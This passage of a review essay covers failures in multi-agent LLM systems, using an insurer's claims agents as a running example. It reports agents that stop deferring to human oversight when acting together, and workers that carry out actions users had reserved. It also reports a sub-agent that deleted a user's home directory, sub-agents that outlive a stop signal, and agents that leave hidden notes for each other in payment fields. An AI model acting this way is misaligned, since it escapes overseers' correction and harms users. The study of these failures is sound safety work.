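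The same arithmetic gives a floor of 0.90 for ten parts. Justifying the 0.99 for each part is harder. As with the insurer's safety case, the figures must be measured again when a model changes. In classical assume-guarantee reasoning, a broken assumption also voids the whole guarantee. The architecture that Bensalem and colleagues propose covers a single agent and does not certify the content of messages between agents. They call the extension to several agents "the most important unfinished business" in the field. Dantas and colleagues likewise list contracts between agents as a direction for research. An insurer therefore could not buy a ready-made proof of this kind for four agents that converse in prose.

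### Corrigible agents that stop deferring when together

In the £8,000 example, each agent keeps its properties and the system still fails. Agents can also lose a property when other agents are present. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that this can happen to corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let humans oversee it, correct it or switch it off.

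Their model extends a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised in 2017. An agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth an amount u that the human knows and the agent does not. Waiting helps because the human will usually block a harmful action, but the human sometimes makes mistakes, at a rate that depends on a number β. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative. If its beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it is corrigible exactly when

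|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

An agent that is unsure about the action therefore waits, and a confident one does not.

Agrawal and colleagues then model two agents overseen by one human. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate and know each other's beliefs, and everyone receives the same true payoff. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other is switched off. The group is corrigible if both agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own choice, and if there is no equilibrium in which an agent strictly prefers not to wait.

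The result depends on f(u₁, u₂), the value when both agents act. If the two values simply add up, individual corrigibility guarantees group corrigibility. The other agent's action then contributes the same expected amount whether the first agent acts, waits or switches off, so it cancels out of the comparison. If the values do not simply add up, the cancellation can fail. Once the second agent acts, what matters to the first is its marginal contribution,

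z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂,

and it will wait only if its beliefs about z pass the corrigibility test. An agent can pass the test for u₁ and fail it for z.

In their worked example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they split a budget 40/60, so f = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, each with a variance of 1, and β = 1. Alone, each agent waits, because 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.5. If the second agent acts, the first agent's marginal contribution is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Its mean is 0.384, and its variance of 0.32 lowers the threshold to 0.16, so the first agent acts too. The same calculation makes the second agent act if the first does, and both acting is the only equilibrium in which neither randomises. An agent that waits lets the human choose to run only the other campaign, which the agent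 expects to lose money.

In this example, each agent on its own only slightly prefers waiting, which it values at 0.49, to acting, which it values at 0.48. However, the case where corrigibility composes is also fragile. If acting together brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent's mean rises from 0.4 to 0.55 and it stops waiting. Agrawal and colleagues report the same effect for several other ways of combining the values, including taking the larger or the smaller of the two.

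In an earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues, two countries' agents respond to a cyber crisis. Each side scores 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. An agent does better by waiting if it expects the other to wait (6 against 4), but better by acting if it expects the other to act (3 against 2). The same two agents could therefore settle on either outcome, and testing one agent alone would not show which.

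The theorem proves that each agent's deference to humans does not guarantee the group's deference. It does not estimate how often real groups stop deferring. Language-model agents do not calculate equilibria. Most deployed agents also communicate or take turns, which Agrawal and colleagues say could make the problem better or worse. The insurer's agents mostly work in sequence, so the model does not fit them closely.

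According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), once a group of people and agents exceeds a certain level of joint autonomy, no scheme can allocate all the responsibility for an outcome while holding each member responsible only for what it caused and could have known.

### Rice's theorem and the finite-system objection

Guarantees about each agent may not make the whole system safe, so a company might prefer to check the system directly. Computability theory limits how general such a check can be. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends this result to interactive agents by treating an agent's full interaction history as the output of a program.

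*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the proof in general form, and it can be adapted to the insurer. Suppose a checker could decide, for any claims program, whether it ever pays a claim twice. For any other program P, we can write a claims program that first runs P, with no access to the bank, and then pays one claim twice. This program makes the double payment only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

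Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to verify. For example, a program with no access to the bank cannot pay anyone twice. The theorem therefore does not show that the insurer's system is impossible to verify.

A further objection is that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, whereas real systems are finite, so a computer could in principle check every state. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which applies results like Rice's to the rules that decide what agents may run, accepts that exact evaluation is possible for restricted systems with inputs of fixed length. The objection is correct, and the question becomes whether a system has few enough states to check in practice.

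The number of joint states grows very quickly. Ten agents with five states each have only 50 states between them if someone checks each agent separately, but together they have

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint states.

Conventional verification software can often handle that many. If every check required a one-second call to a language model, a single pass would take about 113 days on one machine, or roughly a day on 113 machines, which a determined company could afford.

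However, five states per agent is a simplification. A language model's next action depends on the text in its context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a context of 1,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contents. These are too many to enumerate, so a checker has to group them into a few categories, such as "waiting for approval" or "payment failed", and it can miss problems that the categories hide. If the insurer's model has one state called "payment failed" and assumes that no money has moved in that state, a computer could check every joint state and never find the £8,000 payment. To find it, the computer would need separate states for a payment that failed and a payment that succeeded without confirmation.

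Verification also becomes computationally harder when agents run together. Dantas and colleagues explain that standard methods can check a model of one agent in time that grows manageably with the model's size. For several agents running at once, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems of that kind. No algorithm can determine in general what a group of agents could bring about together when each sees only part of the situation and remembers everything it has seen. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case, because agents cannot read each other's internal reasoning. Real agents have limited memory, though, so the finite-system objection applies here too.

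### Whether "emergent" only means "not modelled"

A sceptic could say that nothing in these examples is emergent, that the designer of the claims system simply forgot about lost confirmations, and that the word "emergent" makes an incomplete model sound better than it is. The £8,000 payment supports this view, since any engineer who had included the lost confirmation in the model would have found the fault. Spera's proof also supports it, because it shows that once someone has listed the capabilities and the rules for combining them, software can work out, in time roughly proportional to the length of the list, everything a group of agents can reach.

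The sceptic's view also leads to good engineering. If engineers already understand the interaction that causes a failure, they should model it and, where possible, prevent it in ordinary software, as the payment register does. Calling the failure emergent would not excuse them for failing to look for it.

But Spera's list, like the insurer's list of possible failures, can be incomplete. The basic method records whether an agent has a capability, not how often the agent uses it, so it would miss the £8,000 payment, where two agents each used their legitimate permissions one time too many.

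With conventional code, designers can at least read the rules that govern each part. A language model has no comparable set of rules to read, and in practice people find out how it responds to a particular text by running it. This is emergence in the practical sense that Bedau allows in his footnote, and it is compatible with the sceptic's claim that every failure has an ordinary explanation. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the label on a spare key changed most of one model's decisions. Someone could now add that effect to a model of the system, but before the experiment, nothing in a design document would have singled out the label from the thousands of other phrases the agents read.

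## Experiments on delegation between agents

The insurer paid £8,000 on a £4,000 claim because one agent gave another a slightly wrong account of what had happened. Researchers study failures like this by reading the traces of agent teams that failed. They also run controlled experiments in which a single agent and several differently arranged teams attempt the same tasks.

### What goes wrong in failed runs

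In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Working with six expert annotators, the researchers identified 14 kinds of failure. Faults in the system's design, such as agents repeating finished steps, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input, made up 32.3%, and missing or incorrect checks made up 23.5%. An earlier version of the analysis, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes, put the shares at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, so differences of a few points in these shares mean little.

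Loss of conversation history accounted for 2.8% of failures and withheld information for 0.85%. These figures may understate the harm from handoffs, because most benchmarks score whether a team finished its task, and a team can finish while breaking a limit that the user set.

The models in those traces date from the GPT-4o era. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same list to newer agents that could consult a stronger model, and found that their failed runs mostly involved ignored input from another agent or incorrect verification. Ignored advice was common in software repair but much rarer in a second benchmark, τ²-bench. The mix of failures evidently depends on the task and on how the agents communicate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a system's architecture alone is not enough to predict which of the 14 failures will occur.

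### Requirements that weaken at a handoff

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested handoffs on work similar to the insurer's. Their agents checked bank customers for signs of money laundering, in 100 variants of five cases. Either one agent did everything, three agents worked in sequence, or a coordinator assigned work to specialists. In the teams, each agent saw only what the previous one had written. Li and Wang counted how often an important fact found by one agent was missing when another agent needed it two handoffs later.

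With Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model, the line of agents lost 9 of 16 such facts (56%) and the coordinated team lost 22 of 26 (85%). With gpt-4.1-mini, the line lost 1 of 30 and the team lost 1 of 18. A single agent could not lose any this way because it had no handoffs. The counts are small, and both models were poor at the task overall, with only 8 of 596 runs handling the whole case correctly.

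The lost facts caused errors in both directions. In one case, the missing fact was a warning sign about a hidden owner, and the team failed to investigate. In another, the customer shared a politician's name but not his birth date or nationality. That mismatch was lost, and the team escalated an innocent person. At the insurer, a lost fact could as easily lead to a wrongly refused claim as to a wrongly paid one.

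A requirement can also remain in the text but no longer be binding. If the intake agent writes "Do not pay until the surveyor confirms the cause" and the assessor passes on "surveyor's report to follow", the assessor has kept the mention of the surveyor but dropped the condition on payment. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in 1,296 runs in which a reviewing agent had correctly spotted something that should block an action. When the software passed the blocker on unchanged, no agent took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the handoffs had weakened or lost the blocker, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of runs.

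Sun and colleagues then gave each of 64 damaged handoffs to two executing agents, which chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full description of the blocker reduced the rate to zero. When the handoffs were left damaged but a prompt told the agents to check for authorisation, the rate was 1.6%, so a test that looks only at the final action can miss the damage. These rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because the researchers designed the handoffs to put pressure on the blocker and told the executing agents to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats.

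Better formats do not fully solve the problem. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the first agent list the user's requirements, and software then signed the list so that any change could be detected. Signing doesn't correct the list if the first agent has misread the request. In runs of gpt-oss-20b without an attacker, 11.1% of decisions broke a requirement when the agents used the signed list, compared with 2.8% when they used an ordinary structured record. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

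### A wrong first answer

An agent can also pass on a mistake that the next agent accepts. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested eight teams, each with a planner, an executor and a critic, on 673 multiple-choice questions about code, logic and school-style exams. The planner's "plan" was a first answer, which the executor saw before giving its own. The critic then reviewed both. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model whose version the paper gives inconsistently.

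Barrak concluded that the planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. That rate ranged from 0.79% for Gemini on code to 40.49% for GPT-4o on exam questions. Later agents corrected a wrong answer in 1.27% to 10.01% of cases and made a correct one wrong in 0.25% to 1.90%, depending on the model and role.

This conclusion follows partly from the scoring rule. Every wrong final answer counts as the planner's error unless a later agent changed a right answer to a wrong one. An executor that repeats the planner's mistake is not counted as at fault, even though its job was to solve the question. Later agents also helped more than the conclusion suggests. GPT-4o's first answer was wrong in 213 of 526 exam runs, but Barrak's accuracy figures imply that only 84 of the final answers in those runs were wrong.

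Barrak also credits structured handoffs with large gains, including a rise from 61.4% to 97.6% on code questions for an all-Claude team. But in the structured version, the planner, which sees only the question, was right about 96% of the time, while the same model scored 53.5% when Barrak tested it alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come before the first handoff, probably because the planner's prompt or answer format was better.

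### Five handoffs at 98%

Small losses add up over a chain. Suppose a claim passes through five handoffs, each of which preserves the task 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the task survives all five with probability

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904.

Nearly one claim in ten reaches the end with something important missing. Whether failures at different handoffs are independent matters less than one might expect. If each handoff still fails on 2% of all claims, the bound that Bensalem and colleagues use implies that at least 90% of claims arrive with nothing important missing. That share rises to 98% if every handoff fails on the same difficult claims.

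A check after each handoff can help a great deal. If it finds and repairs 80% of the losses, only 0.4% get through each time, and the chain preserves 0.996⁵ ≈ 98.0% of claims. But checkers also damage good work. If the check spoils 1% of correct handoffs, which is within the range that Barrak measured for later agents, each handoff succeeds with probability

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.9862,

and the chain preserves only 0.9862⁵ ≈ 93.3%. The check has lost more than half its benefit. A checker that runs on the same model as the other agents may also find fewer than 80% of the losses, because of correlated error.

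Errors that compound make the chain much worse. Each vague summary may leave the next agent with a harder job, so that the failure rates rise from 2% to 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. The chain then preserves

0.98 × 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 73.2%.

The insurer would have to measure each of its handoffs in sequence to learn which calculation applies.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a similar bound for agents that work in parallel. If errors are independent and any uncorrected error spoils the result, *n* agents fail at most *n* times as often as one. A central agent that catches a share *d* of the errors lowers the bound to *n*(1 − *d*) times.

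### How the arrangement of agents affects errors

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Single agents and teams had the same tools and total computing budget. In independent teams, agents worked separately and software joined their answers without comparing them. Agents in decentralised teams debated with each other. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work, and hybrid teams added some direct discussion between agents.

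| Arrangement | Error amplification in traces | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It cannot mean that 17 times as many tasks failed, because a single agent already failed more than half of them. Kim and colleagues report that failed tasks increased by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The values in the last column, calculated from their average success rates, are slightly lower. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, amplification did not significantly predict success.

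The results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Centralised teams raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research different questions at once. Independent teams cut success from 56.8% to 17.0% on planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before.

An orchestrator sometimes preserved information better than a single agent. Centralised teams omitted something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Li and Wang found the opposite, so an orchestrator does not reliably lose or preserve context. Coordination failures, such as two agents taking the same job, occurred only in teams that communicated. Their rate ranged from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones. The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer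 models have since replaced all three.

### Authority that widens along a chain

Suppose the insurer replaces its shared credential with separate ones, so that the intake agent can no longer pay anyone. The intake agent can still write to the payment agent, "The customer is in urgent need, please release £500 now." If the payment agent obeys, it uses its own permission on behalf of an agent that has no permission to pay, and the money goes out without proper authority even though each permission is set correctly. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem.

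*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 600 office tasks with no attacker. In each task, the user asks for some work but explicitly reserves certain actions. For example, the user might ask for a batch of supplier payments but forbid anyone to issue them before approval. The tools for the reserved actions are available throughout. In hierarchies, supervisors divide up the work and only the workers at the bottom use tools, so a worker can carry out a reserved action at the request of a supervisor that had no authority to ask for it.

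Single agents carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, averaged over five models, compared with 0.7% for networks of equal agents and 11.7% for hierarchies. In hierarchies, the rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. Deeper hierarchies also had more workers and handoffs, but the number of agents does not explain the increase, because a network of eight equal agents stayed below 1%. Hierarchies also completed more tasks, 97.1% compared with about 86%, which gives companies a good reason to use them.

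Behaviour varies among current models. Hierarchies made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, carried out reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks, the same rate as Sol working alone. Problems arose when Xu and colleagues put Sol in charge of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers. The table averages their results over four hierarchies.

| Lead and workers | User's limit weakened or lost | Reserved action carried out |
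|---|---|---|
| Sol and Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Nano and Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Sol and Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |

Sol often dropped the user's limit when it restated the task. Sol workers rarely acted on the omission, but Nano workers did. The mixed team, in which Sol delegated to Nano, had a higher failure rate than either uniform team, and nobody could have predicted that rate from the models' results alone (1.0% for Sol and 0.3% for Nano). A company that wants to save money has a strong reason to choose this combination.

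Lost wording explains only some of the violations. In three-level hierarchies of Qwen3.7 Plus, workers carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the language model that judged the traces found the limit weakened or missing in 1.3%. The judge missed about a sixth of the losses that humans identified in a validation sample, far too few to explain the difference. Some workers apparently received the limit and overstepped it anyway. It is unclear why they did this much more often under a supervisor than alone.

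Software that compared each action with the user's original request reduced violations in every configuration and changed task completion by at most 4.5 points. Passing a set of permissions down the chain worked less well. Agents narrowed the permissions too far, and completion fell by up to 36.3 points.

Xu and colleagues also describe a real incident from July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent running with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised.

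Authority can also outlast a task. Suppose the assessor starts a sub-agent to book a surveyor, and the customer then withdraws the claim. The insurer stops the assessor, but the sub-agent is a separate process with its own credential, so it may keep booking and paying for visits unless the software passes on the stop signal. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) lists ways agents overstep through steps that each look reasonable, including unauthorised follow-up operations and effects that outlast the task. To find a surviving sub-agent, engineers would have to stop the supervising agent partway through the task and keep recording, because an experiment that ends when the task is complete would not reveal one.

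### Whether these failures are emergent

A sceptic could attribute most of this to bad instructions and weak models. System design was the largest category of failure that Cemri and colleagues found, and they raised success by 9.4 points in one test and 15.6 in another by changing the design but not the model. The wrong first answers in Barrak's study were ordinary errors by one model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that no handoff format can help if a worker invents a meaning for accurate evidence. Companies can also avoid some delegation failures by using a single agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites earlier work which found that one agent with the same tools often does as well as a team for much less money.

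The sceptic is right about much of the evidence. A sub-agent that keeps running after it should have stopped is a foreseeable design fault that any engineer can find by listing the processes and stop signals. A wrong first answer comes from one agent, and the team at most fails to correct it. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish existing weaknesses that interaction amplifies from failures that can occur only in a group. An uncorrected first answer is one of the amplified weaknesses.

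The objection applies less well to weakened requirements. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, an agent had already identified the blocker correctly, and in *MasDrift* the user had stated the limit explicitly. The poor instruction came from another agent during the run, so no human could have corrected it in advance.

The mixed team of Sol and Nano is the clearest remaining case of behaviour that is emergent in the practical sense. Sol's careless restatements and Nano's readiness to act on them are arguably both traits of single models, which a developer could test separately. But as with the label on the spare key, a developer would have had little reason to look beforehand, because standard tests of either model alone would have shown almost no violations.

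### What fixed teams leave out

Controlled experiments can show that an arrangement causes a failure, because researchers change the arrangement and keep the tasks, tools and models the same. However, they cover a narrow range of conditions. *MasDrift* used synthetic workplaces and English-language tasks, and no user answered questions during the tasks. An insurer's agents, by contrast, would work for months, with changing software and customers who reply.

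*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures that developers had reported on GitHub into 65 types, and 63% of the reports fell into types with no counterpart on Cemri and colleagues' list. A closer look at 50 of the reports put the share at 78%, but the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, so the exact figure is uncertain.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies some other failures that arise only when agents hold private information or serve separate principals, the people or organisations they act for. Researchers cannot produce these failures by repeatedly running a team in one shared workspace. For instance, if the insurer's assessor negotiates with a repair firm's agent, passing on everything it knows might make the handoff faithful but breach the customer's privacy.

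Even with a fixed team of agents, researchers may not notice a failure or agree on its cause. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. When several language models compared the same final answers with the correct ones, they gave different accounts of what had gone wrong. The share of failures that a study attributes to delegation therefore depends partly on which model labels them.

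## Experiments on shared models, memory and tools

Mistakes can spread between agents by many more routes through shared components than through delegation. At the insurer, a claim goes through three handoffs, but all four agents read and write the claims file. Each agent can therefore influence the other three, which makes twelve possible routes.

The effects that spread along those routes depend on what the agents share. Agents built on the same base model tend to make the same mistakes. A false statement stored in shared memory reaches every agent that later reads it. A shared tool or credential gives agents an unplanned way to signal to each other, and they can also interfere with each other when using it. The largest experiments are on shared models.

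### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that compared arrangements of agents) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard (71 models), the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models), it was 42%. Guessing there would give only about 13%, because most of the questions had ten options.

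This measure suits the insurer's problem because different wrong amounts from the assessor and the reviewer can alert someone to a mistake, while the same wrong amount from both looks like confirmation.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. Pairs of accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. All these models are now old, but the pattern persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

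Some of this agreement comes from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly, and found that some near-unanimous "errors" came from flaws in the test. Multiple-choice questions also tend to include one especially tempting wrong option, so two models that err for unrelated reasons will still agree more often than random guessers would. The comparison with guessing therefore overstates how much the models have in common.

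### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers met this problem four decades ago, when some hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and putting the outputs to a vote. Their calculations assumed that the programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran every program on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99%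 of the time. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent.

The shared faults were subtle and arose because programmers misunderstood the same pieces of mathematics. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees but not 180. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, and the common faults appeared at both universities.

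Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original conclusion covered only one small application, and Knight and Leveson accepted that voting might still work, though less well than if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence where software must be extremely reliable.

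Four agents built on the same base model have far more in common than the 27 students did. Reid and colleagues noted in 2025 that even agents built on different models often share training data, architecture and training methods.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose the insurer replaces its reviewer with three checkers that vote on whether to approve each claim, and each checker is wrong on 10% of claims. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

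3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8% of claims.

Now suppose that half of each checker's errors have a cause common to all three, such as a badly worded policy clause that every copy of the model misreads. On 5% of claims, all three are wrong together. On the other 95%, each errs independently at a rate of 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0526, which keeps its total at 10%. The majority is then wrong with probability

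0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8% of claims.

The vote still beats a single checker, but it lets through twice as many mistakes as the insurer would expect. Extra checkers hardly help.

| Checkers | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority if half of errors have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

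The values in the last column cannot fall below 5%, however many checkers are added. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves more generally that as a group of equally correlated models grows, its error rate approaches a limit that can be above zero.

Half is close to what researchers measure. In the example, the correlation between two checkers' errors is 0.47, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always err together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models from nine providers on a mix of standard benchmarks, and 0.38 on a harder one.

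Correlation can be converted into a number of votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics in which *k* judges with average correlation φ are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. By the same formula, the insurer's three checkers are worth about 1.5.

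When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of the 100 people who had labelled the same item, and many of the items were ambiguous. Ambiguity explains only part of the result, because even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

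An average correlation can hide the cases that matter most, in which every model fails. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 missed the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between each pair of models predicted that all of them would miss only 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate rests on few problems, but the models were varied and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model missed the same 10 of 79 science questions when Chen removed the multiple-choice options, but with the options there was no question that every model missed. An insurer's assessor has to produce an amount without a list of options, so its task is closer to the harder format.

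### Many agents making one choice

Agents running on the same model also make similar choices when no answer is right or wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents began building a game together. Each could create a branch, a named line of work in the shared code, and 18 chose the name "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler.

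The habit that causes duplicate names, a minor problem, can also jam a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Asking often fails as a tactic because every agent adopts it. It is reasonable for an agent that has the queue to itself, and a test of one agent might well show it succeeding. However, the figures come from a single run, and a per-agent limit would have prevented the flood of requests. Anthropic also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

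The insurer's payment credential could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If the bank limits the number of requests per credential, an intake agent that keeps checking whether a customer has been paid could use up the limit and stop the payment agent from paying anyone. An agent could also use the credential to leave a note for another agent in a payment's reference field, and engineers who log only the handoffs would miss it. A shared package server, which supplies software to many agents, played a part in the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

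### Agents that follow one another

Two agents can also make the same mistake because one copies the other. Reid and colleagues distinguish this conformity from the effects of a shared model, because conformity arises during the interaction while a shared model is part of the system's design. But the two can reinforce each other, since an agent that already leans towards a wrong answer is easily persuaded of it.

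Most experiments on conformity adapt Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, in which people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing others give it. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) put 3,299 reasoning questions to models of the GPT-4o generation after six scripted agents had answered. When the six gave the same wrong answer, five leading models abandoned an average of 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone. The figure rose to 31.3% when the six had been right in earlier rounds. It was highest, at 47.2%, when the six had been wrong in earlier rounds and were now right, so the models lost more correct answers by distrusting the other agents than by conforming to them.

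Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found lower rates of conformity in 12 newer open-weight models, which anyone can download. Facing seven wrong peers, the models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% when told to reason first. One small model raised the average by conforming in 40.8% of trials, while none of the others exceeded 16.9%. The tasks differed from those of Weng and colleagues, so the two studies do not show that models have become more independent. *CONCAT* (2026) notes that such experiments usually present either a unanimous group or a tightly controlled split, whereas real agents meet a mixture of right and wrong answers. Models that start out confident also tend to resist conforming.

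Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's judgement before it sees the others'. The insurer could easily do this by making the reviewer record its own amount before it opens the assessor's. This would prevent the reviewer from copying the assessor, but both agents could still misread a policy in the same way.

### False records and leaks through shared files

A bad entry in a shared memory can affect every later claim that depends on it, whereas a bad message between two agents usually affects only one. Suppose the assessor misreads a policy and writes in the shared notes that it covers slow leaks. If 40 claims a day depend on that point and staff check the notes every five working days, up to 200 claims could be decided wrongly before anyone corrects the entry. Three checkers that rely on the note will all approve those claims, even if they run on models from three different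 companies.

A false entry can also come to seem better supported than it is. Once the reviewer approves a claim based on the note, the file contains two statements that slow leaks are covered, and a later agent may treat them as separate evidence although both come from one misreading. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents work together over long periods, a false mailing list misled several agents.

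The same routes can carry true information to the wrong place. Suppose a customer explains a late claim by mentioning a stay in hospital, and the intake agent properly records this in the file. A booking agent then reads the file for her address, writes to a plumber to arrange the repair, and mentions that she has just come out of hospital. Each agent had permission to read the file and a good reason to do so. Testing the booking agent alone would probably not reveal the problem, because it would have no medical details to pass on. The case resembles the one at a financial firm that Kaptein and colleagues describe, except that here the information leaves the company.

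Software can prevent this leak by showing the booking agent only a name, an address and suitable times. But in Li and Wang's experiments, agents that saw only part of a case lost important facts. The booking agent might need to know, for instance, that the customer cannot climb stairs. The insurer has to decide field by field what each agent needs, which takes more work than giving all of them the whole file.

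The studies of correlated error can't show how common false records or leaks are, because their questions were separate and left nothing in a shared memory. The insurer could measure both in a test copy of the file. It could plant a false policy note and count the claims the note changes before an agent questions it. It could also plant an invented personal detail and search every outgoing message for it, although a simple search would miss a paraphrase.

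### Whether mixing models helps

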